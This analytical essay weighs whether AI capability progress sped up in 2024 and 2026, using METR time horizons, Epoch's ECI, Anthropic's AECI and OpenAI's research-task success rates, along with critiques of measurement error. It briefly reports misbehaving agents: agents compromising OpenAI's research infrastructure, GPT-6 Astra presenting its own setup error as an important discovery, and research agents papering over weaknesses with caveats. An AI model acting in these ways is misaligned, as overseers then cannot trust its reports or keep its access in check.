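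METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, because its contractors came to each task without that background. It also notes that top engineers would be faster, and that counting failed attempts would have made the times longer. Witkin is right that three people from one network cannot represent all programmers, and "a 12-hour task" is best read as one that takes 12 hours for someone like METR's contractors. But the case for a break with history depends on how fast the time horizon grows, and an error in the human times need not change that rate.

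### Lewis on the missing unit

Gregory Lewis made a more fundamental objection in an August 2026 essay, which Nguyen and Fithian list among the critiques of METR's work. He argues that no existing measure can show how much better one model is than another. Similarly, a maths test can show that one pupil is better than another, but scores of six and four do not show that the first pupil is 50% better.

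He illustrates this with two Claude models. By his figures, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale the gain is 1.3 doublings, which sounds more sensible, but taking logarithms turns exponential progress into linear progress.

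*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, suggested that the exponential trend followed almost automatically from fitting logistic curves. A METR employee replied that other curves, even a crude straight line, produce the same trend. The employee said the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of how long they take humans, and models' total scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate. Lewis finds that each six-percentage-point increase in a model's score on the whole task set corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon.

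The employee answers the charge that the curve creates the trend, but Lewis suggests the trend could also arise because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. A question that a mathematician answers in a day might take an amateur months of study. If so, the exponential trend reflects how humans cope with difficulty, and AI's ability could be growing linearly.

The ECI has the same problem. Its equation uses a logistic curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but give different gaps. Lewis considers this a minor issue for the broad trend. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models, since benchmark designers aim for tests that separate the best models of the day.

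The ECI and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, but Lewis suggests that both accelerations may reflect the same artefact, in which case they are not independent evidence of a break. At the time, the best models were moving from the very short tasks in METR's set to the longer ones in HCAST. A longer task resembles a chain of short steps, so a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole task. The total score then rises faster even if ability improves at the same rate as before, and METR's formula converts that faster rise into a faster-growing time horizon.

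Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 along with many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which tilted the index towards their strengths. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, which is a single benchmark and so has no mix of tests to shift, showed no acceleration.

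Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it comes from only one benchmark. A good test would let METR's formula vary how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. Barry lists that among the changes he could not make for his March note, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply, so neither can settle the matter. The artefact would also explain only one bend, where short tasks give way to longer ones. If progress sped up again after 2024, that would need another explanation.

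In its published replies, METR defends a narrower claim than the one Lewis attacks. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the estimates. He stood by the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, but thought the exact figure for any one model mattered much less.

### Errors that bend the curve and errors that don't

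If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should on every task, every time horizon would be double what it should be. The line on the logarithmic chart would be one doubling higher, but its slope would be the same. The choice between the geometric mean and the ordinary average also shifts the line without changing its slope, as long as it affects all task times by about the same factor.

Even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the measured doubling time if it grows evenly. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. If the recorded times were right for the shortest tasks and gradually drifted to twice the true time for the longest, the recorded range would be a factor of 20,000, and a true doubling time of seven months would be measured as about six and a half.

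Errors in the times for long tasks alone can create a false break in the trend. Suppose METR's task times are accurate up to four hours but double the true value for tasks of eight hours or more. A model whose time horizon rises from four hours to eight will then appear to reach 16, so one doubling looks like two. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could have misjudged the acceleration of 2025 this way, because most of the long tasks have no measured times. Barry thinks the longest recorded times are probably too long, because the largest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be overestimates. But when he capped all task times at eight hours, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours.

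METR has corrected one small source of false acceleration. Until March 2026, its software included a term that favoured flatter curves, which tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent estimates by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR considers the task set it introduced in January an improvement, but the new set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

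Progress could also falsely appear to break with its past trend if developers concentrate training on the skills a test happens to contain. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original set, the range where the best models of 2025 were advancing. Many tasks of that length in HCAST were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which AI companies had their own reasons to train on. Real gains on those subjects would then look like gains in software work generally.

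False plateaus usually occur when models approach the highest score a test allows. On MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, Lee reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Models can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Anyone who followed only MMLU would think progress had almost stopped in 2024, just as reasoning models arrived.

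METR's estimates become erratic near the top of their range, and the margin of error widens, because the best models fail too few of the tasks. Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people could also make progress appear to level off. If its times for the longest tasks were half what they should be, a model that improved from four-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks would appear not to have improved. A run of similar estimates above 16 hours would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau, and a sudden jump to 60 hours would be equally weak evidence of a break with history.

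## Whether the pace of progress has changed

Analysts claim that the pace changed twice, in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and in 2026, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence for the 2024 change is much stronger, partly because two more years of models have come out since then.

### The speed-up of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, meaning no change of pace. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five all accelerated, ranging from a barely curved line to a hyperbola.

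A flexible curve can fit past data well by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores of early models only, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, and recorded the error. Then it added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. Finally, it dropped data points to see whether a different curve would have predicted best.

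Other curves predicted better than the single straight line on three of the four measures. The pair of lines predicted best overall. In it, reasoning models start higher and improve two to three times as fast, so 2024 brought both a level shift and a slope change. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the new pace is uncertain. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the test can show that progress sped up but provides little evidence about whether it will level off.

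Epoch AI doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. In the same few months, companies trained models to reason at length, used much more RL, and let models use more computing power on each question. The date is also a little uncertain. Epoch AI now gives the ECI's pace as 14 points a year since late 2024, but Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that Epoch AI puts the start of the faster trend in early 2024. That would be some months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models would explain only part of the change.

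On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not trained models for such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

METR's doubling times also get shorter when the count starts later. The last three rows come from METR's January 2026 update.

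| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original estimate | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods in the table overlap, so it understates the contrast between the early years and the recent ones. *METR Time Horizons* separates them and finds threefold growth a year before 2024 and tenfold growth afterwards. Tenfold is well below the seventeenfold annual growth implied by METR's 89-day doubling time, so even analysts working from the same update disagree about the new pace.

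Some of the speed-up may come from the measuring scale, as Lewis suspected. It might also have happened slightly earlier, because models were then crossing the range from 3 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found much easier than the range from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Still, three measures agree, and the curves were tested on models that were not used to fit them. It is fair to conclude that progress on programming and mathematics tests sped up around 2024, probably by a factor of two or more.

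### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from internal and public benchmarks. For years its models' scores stayed close to a straight line that rose 15 to 16 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored about 153 and that Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. At the earlier pace, this two-month gain of about eight points would have taken about six months.

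The line rose by about 2.6 points in those two months. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points above it, or about four months ahead of it.

Anthropic published two estimates of the new slope. If the trend line bends at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate covers only two months, so it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

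Forecasting AI Futures calculated that, in the fastest version, Mythos Preview would have a 50% time horizon of 87 hours. If that horizon then doubled every month, by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take people five years. The blog didn't think this likely, and it hasn't happened. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and in the autumn the best models had a time horizon of about a working week.

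Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old AECI line. This is weaker evidence against a change of pace than it seems. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus tier, and a smaller model can stay on the old line while the company's best model rises above it. Opus 4.7 also came too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development.

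### Mythos Preview against the rest of the industry

Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for Mythos Preview when Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote his analysis that spring, but Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's figures to the public ECI scale and found the model roughly on trend. Marcus cited Naam's chart in May as a reason for calm.

Todd at first treated the two indexes as rival measurements, and guessed that Anthropic's contained more coding and agent tasks and Epoch AI's more mathematics at the top end. A reader replied that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic, and that Naam had only rescaled them so that Mythos Preview could be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. So the charts differ only in which models they compare it with. Mythos Preview was well above the line for Anthropic's earlier models and close to the line for the industry's best.

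The conversion isn't exact. Todd had heard that the estimate of about 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Naam's number for the older Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public figure.

The public scale sets GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, scores would have reached 159 in April 2026 and 165 in September. Mythos Preview was at about 161, perhaps a little less. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The public frontier rose by 16 points in 13 months, or just under 15 points a year, which is barely faster than before. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen a bit faster, by 16.4 points a year since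 August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Four explanations for the jump

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was above the trend line by chance, which Todd thought was possible. One model has little effect on a long trend. He would have had to drop that explanation if the next models had all been above the line too.

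Catching up explains why the model was unusual for Anthropic but not for the industry. Suppose a company is five points behind a frontier rising 14 points a year, and draws level in six months. It has gained 12 points in half a year, or 24 a year, which is 1.7 times the frontier's pace, even though the frontier hasn't sped up. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. But this can explain a faster pace only until Anthropic draws level, after which it could keep up that pace only by moving ahead. On the public index, its released models were still slightly behind OpenAI's in the autumn.

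Mythos Preview may also have been an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times the size. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that its training took around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That roughly matched Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest training runs, but it could still have been a big step for Anthropic. A company that makes such a step gets some of its future progress early and can't make another every two months, so this explanation implies a level shift.

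The remaining possibility is a lasting change of pace. Todd considered two ways it could come about:

- Models might be learning general planning skills that carry over from long tasks to longer ones. A reader objected that a junior developer who becomes good at projects lasting weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at guiding projects that last years.
- AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the effect too small, since he put the resulting rise in the overall rate of progress at only about 1.2-fold.

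Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said it could not publish the details and did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

Todd found chance, catching up and a larger model the most plausible explanations. One test he proposed was whether Mythos Preview would reach six hours on METR's 80% time horizon, which he thought would amount to six months of progress in two. According to Naam, it reached about four hours, which is below Todd's threshold but above the trend. Opus 4.6 was at 71 minutes in February, so a doubling time of four months would have given about 100 minutes in April. Four hours is more than one doubling above that. The 80% figures are shaky, but they are consistent with the AECI in placing the model several months ahead of trend.

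Todd also looked at revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration may reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. If one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total. He was also watching the cost of renting AI chips, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year.

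### A restart in pretraining

Late in 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its models' perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, and it reflects only pretraining. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely options.

Perplexity changed very little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better again. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come from later stages of training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

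Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Models divide text into pieces in different ways, and OpenAI changed its method with GPT-4o, so perplexities from before and after the change may not be comparable. OpenAI also admits that it had little unseen text to test on. But the change of method can't explain the improvement during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

If the curve is right, the critics who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stalled were correct about OpenAI, but the stall has ended. Better pretraining would then be a new source of progress in 2026, but it would not necessarily make progress faster. The public ECI rose at nearly the same rate before and after the stall ended, as it would if better pretraining made up for smaller gains from RL.

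### METR's update of November 2026

METR's tasks had become too easy to show whether Mythos Preview was the start of a change in pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a wider set of tests on public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

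The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set. On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Faisal and Newsroom America, which summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage, both compare the new doubling time of 3.6 months with four months on the old chart. The four-month figure is close to METR's January estimate for the period since 2023. METR's original estimate was seven months, so comparing 3.6 with seven shows a large acceleration, but most of it happened in 2024. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days that METR gave in January for the period since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months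 means tenfold growth a year, the rate that *METR Time Horizons* found at the start of the year and expected to fall in 2026 or 2027. The chart does not yet show that fall or a second acceleration.

METR's new task set includes longer tasks, but how long they take people is less certain. Most of the human times in the set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. If the estimates for the longest tasks are wrong, progress could appear to speed up or level off when it has not.

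An independent check came out nine days later. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results after treating the human times as uncertain, where METR's own analysis takes them as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the margins of error 14% wider.
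- Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time holds up well because these errors affect all models about equally. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and time horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

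### Tasks that need judgement

METR also added tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, along with a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

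Models are also improving at work that requires judgement. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's test designs "clearly below the bar", while the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar". These results show that models are worse at judgement than at checkable work, but they don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at judgement. A change from one verbal grade to another over a year can't be converted into a doubling time to compare with the 3.6-month one.

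METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends in performance on them to stay hard to establish. There are also very few such tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

### How long a change takes to show

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the doubling time then rises from four months to eight. After t months, the old trend would have produced t/4 doublings and the new one produces t/8, so the gap is t/8 doublings.

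| Months after the change | Old trend (hours) | New trend (hours) | Old trend higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 23 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 2 |
| 12 | 128 | 45 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 256 | 64 | 4 |

If progress slowed from a doubling every four months to one every eight, it would be one doubling behind the old trend after eight months. The historical error on a single model is about that size, which is too large to detect the slowdown from one new model. The error can be even larger, as with Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was about two and a half doublings above METR's estimate. The slowdown would take 20 months to open a gap of that size. METR's David Rein said at the time that such measurements are very noisy, Lee reported.

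Several models together give better evidence of a slowdown than one does. Suppose a new model arrives every two months and 95% of measurements fall within a factor of two of the true value, so the standard deviation is about half a doubling. Suppose also that the pace drops by 0.125 doublings a month, and that someone estimating the drop knows the old trend and the date of the change. The standard error of the estimate would be 0.11 after two models, almost as large as the drop itself, and 0.046 after four, when the slowdown would be fairly clear. Detecting a slowdown takes longer in practice because nobody knows the date of the change in advance, and an error in the time for one long task affects several models at once.

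A speed-up becomes visible sooner than a slowdown of the same proportion. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the gap from the old trend grows by one doubling every four months. This slightly helps the case for a break. If the pace had doubled in the spring of 2026 and stayed at that rate, GPT-6 Astra should have been more than a doubling above the old trend by September, and the November chart shows no sign of that. If the pace had instead halved in June, the change would be much harder to spot, because by November the best model would be only about a third below the old trend.

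### Release dates, unreleased models and the choice of start

Charts like METR's plot models by release date, and the timing of a release is partly a business decision. Mythos Preview's gain of eight points in two months is a pace of 48 points a year. Todd noted that if a full release took another month, one could count three months instead, which would lower the pace to 32. METR tests public models, sometimes well after their release, and skips some.

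More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company's models improve steadily and it releases one every six months, its latest public model is three months old on average. If it switches to every two months, the average age falls to one month. The public sees a one-time gain of two months' progress, and then improvement continues at the same rate as before. To guard against this effect, Epoch AI repeated its test with daily scores, which it filled in between releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

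The answer for 2026 depends most on whether unreleased models are included, and Zvi's case against a one-time jump relies on them. Including them raised the estimated acceleration on the AECI from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, the figure in METR's November report on Anthropic.

An unreleased model's score is evidence of what the company can build, but comparing it with earlier scores is fair only if those also include unreleased models. Suppose a company's internal models are always three months ahead of its public ones, on a trend of 14 points a year. An analyst who uses public models for the earlier scores and an internal model for the latest adds 3.5 points to the last reading. Over a single year, that makes a steady gain of 14 points look like 17.5, or 25% faster.

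Whether progress seems to have sped up depends as much on the baseline as on the latest measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Estimates for a single year can also change. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, and called progress somewhat faster than before but not much. After the autumn's model releases, Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 was about three and a half months, or 107 days.

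The table below shows the time horizons Lee lists, plus GPT-6 Astra at 40 hours in September 2026. METR used different tasks for GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Doubling time up to the next model (months) | Doubling time up to GPT-6 Astra (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.7 | 3.6 |
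| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In every column, doubling times were clearly longer before o1 than after it. The differences among the later models mean much less. From GPT-5 onwards, progress seems to slow, with the doubling time going from 3.0 months to 4.0. But if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 8 hours, which is well within METR's margin of error, the doubling time would go from 4.2 months to 3.0, and progress across the same three models would seem to speed up.

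## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work

All these doubling times come from checkable tasks, which also suit reinforcement learning best. If a model's task is to start a profitable business, nobody can grade the attempt until a year later, and luck affects the result as much as skill does. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but people are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to get higher grades without doing better work. AI progress could therefore break with history in programming and mathematics while remaining slow in most jobs.

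Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, but warned that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. WeirdML showed no speed-up, and the newest models have only become borderline useful on METR's judgement tasks. But habits learned on checkable tasks, such as noticing a mistake and trying another approach, may carry over to everything else.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, describes a possible example of this carry-over in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. In November 2026 he told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write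 the first issues. Little of this work is programming, but nobody can know for a year whether the business will earn $20,000. A few demonstrations by an expert user also can't establish a success rate. Doing so requires a large number of ordinary jobs, which OpenAI has begun to count.

### OpenAI's count of its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the jobs that the company's researchers give them. On jobs that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded on their own 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

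Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian summary of the report.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
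| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Results are similar for broader groupings. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists August-to-October figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The lowest figure is for programming, the subject in which AI is supposed to be strongest. A subject can be much harder to check at work than in benchmarks. Code is easy to check when somebody has already written good tests for it, but code for serving a model to millions of people must also fit into a large private system and run fast on expensive hardware, and tests for all of that may not exist. The jobs at the top of the table may also be shorter.

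OpenAI tested its agents on real requests from its researchers rather than on a fixed exam. An earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration*, describes how it judged the results. OpenAI used an AI classifier to find evidence of how each session had turned out, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions whose outcome stayed uncertain, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI revised the method for November but kept the general approach.

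Leaving out uncertain sessions could make the measured success rate too high or too low. For example, if a fifth of sessions were uncertain and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true rate would be between 37% (if all the uncertain sessions failed) and 57% (if they all succeeded). The classifier may also overcount successes, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

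A more serious problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. If a fifth of the requests were for monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, and the rest were for serving code, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate would be 36%. If monitoring then grew to two fifths of the requests, the overall rate would rise to 47% even if the agents got no better at either task. Such a shift may have happened, because monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some real improvement.

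The November rates are for agents working alone, and agents finish more tasks when a researcher steps in. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, agents with some help would have finished more than 70% of such tasks, twice the rate they managed alone.

### Naam's argument

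In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these data to challenge the charts on which most forecasts of a break rely. Naam argues that AI companies and testers have had to measure AI on tasks that a machine can mark, which favours tidy problems over messy real work. The companies' own records now allow a direct comparison. Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though it covers only one period.

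Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. To find what benchmarks would predict, he uses a rule of thumb that this 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. The predictions are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, which implies they were roughly six hours and nine hours. The time horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long.

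Someone who expects exponential growth could accept a large gap, because a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. Naam's second claim therefore matters more. He finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap is widening.

He has no comparable figures from Anthropic, because the company has not published data in such detail.

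### Whether the comparison is fair

Both figures in Naam's comparison are for 80% success, where the benchmark results are least reliable. The task-by-task reanalysis of METR's results concluded that its 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. If that is right, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, and corrected benchmark figures would have predicted most of what OpenAI found.

The human times differ too, because METR's contractors were new to each task. Naam grants that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours. Naam points out that 33 is still much more than ten, but the two corrections together would more than close the gap. Nobody has measured either correction well, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

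Some requests at work are also impossible, for example because a researcher's request is ambiguous or the agent's tools break. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 56% of them to reach 50%. Impossible requests therefore lower the 80% time horizon more than the 50% one. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and says that other reasonable adjustments don't change his conclusions.

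None of these corrections would make a gap widen if they stay the same from month to month. But the evidence for widening covers only four months. At Epoch AI's pace of 14 ECI points a year, Naam's rule predicts slightly less than one doubling in that time, a small change to detect in noisy data. The period was also unusual because on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant restrictions. The shutdown and restrictions may have made some of the agents' jobs harder.

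The published figures for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. METR's curve for the chance of success needs two points, and OpenAI gives two for each month. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range, gives these time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

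The time horizon at 50% success, meaning the length of task that agents could finish half the time, doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's November chart but faster than METR's original seven months. The length of task they could finish 80% of the time hardly grew, as Naam also found.

However, these estimates rest on only two data points for each month. If the true figure for long tasks in March was 15% instead of 13%, the doubling time at 50% falls to 3.6 months, the same as METR's. If it was 11%, the doubling time rises to almost seven months. Over that range, the 80% time horizon for March varies from 6 to 22 minutes, so it could have nearly tripled by October or even fallen. Naam's estimate is firmer because he could also use OpenAI's results for shorter tasks. Still, anyone who says that real work is falling behind should specify the success rate,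 since users need different levels of reliability.

### Work at Epoch AI

OpenAI's researchers write code for a living, so their requests are still close to what AI is trained on. For a report in October, Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks closer to an office job. The tasks came from the organisation's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

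In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's researchers graded AI models' work by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. The score is the share of those requirements that a model meets, and only a score of 100% would make it fine to hand the task over to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision if it had come from an employee.

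The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

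In November Epoch AI repeated the test with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee. So Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could not yet replace the staff of a small research organisation.

Counting a task as passed only when a model meets every requirement can hide a lot of progress. If a task has ten separate requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 95%, it will do so about six times in ten. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the remaining requirements may be the hard ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

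AI has made some progress on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes Anson Ho's attempt in February 2026 to get the best agents of the time to do his job there. They failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI then took that task out of the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Removing tasks as soon as models can do them lowers the average score, because the remaining tasks are harder.

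Agents did worse at open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

Their reviewers found some of the agents' early ideas impressive. But the agents soon dropped those ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews pointed out a weakness, they added a caveat and carried on. Both agents stopped with over half the budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures look much like GPT-6 Astra's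 at Epoch AI. In both cases the agent could carry out the steps but misjudged what the results were worth, and had no automatic test to correct it.

### Freelance projects

Epoch AI's tests have not run long enough to give a trend, but the Remote Labor Index gives one over nine months. It consists of paid freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design, video and animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects for which a client would accept the AI's work.

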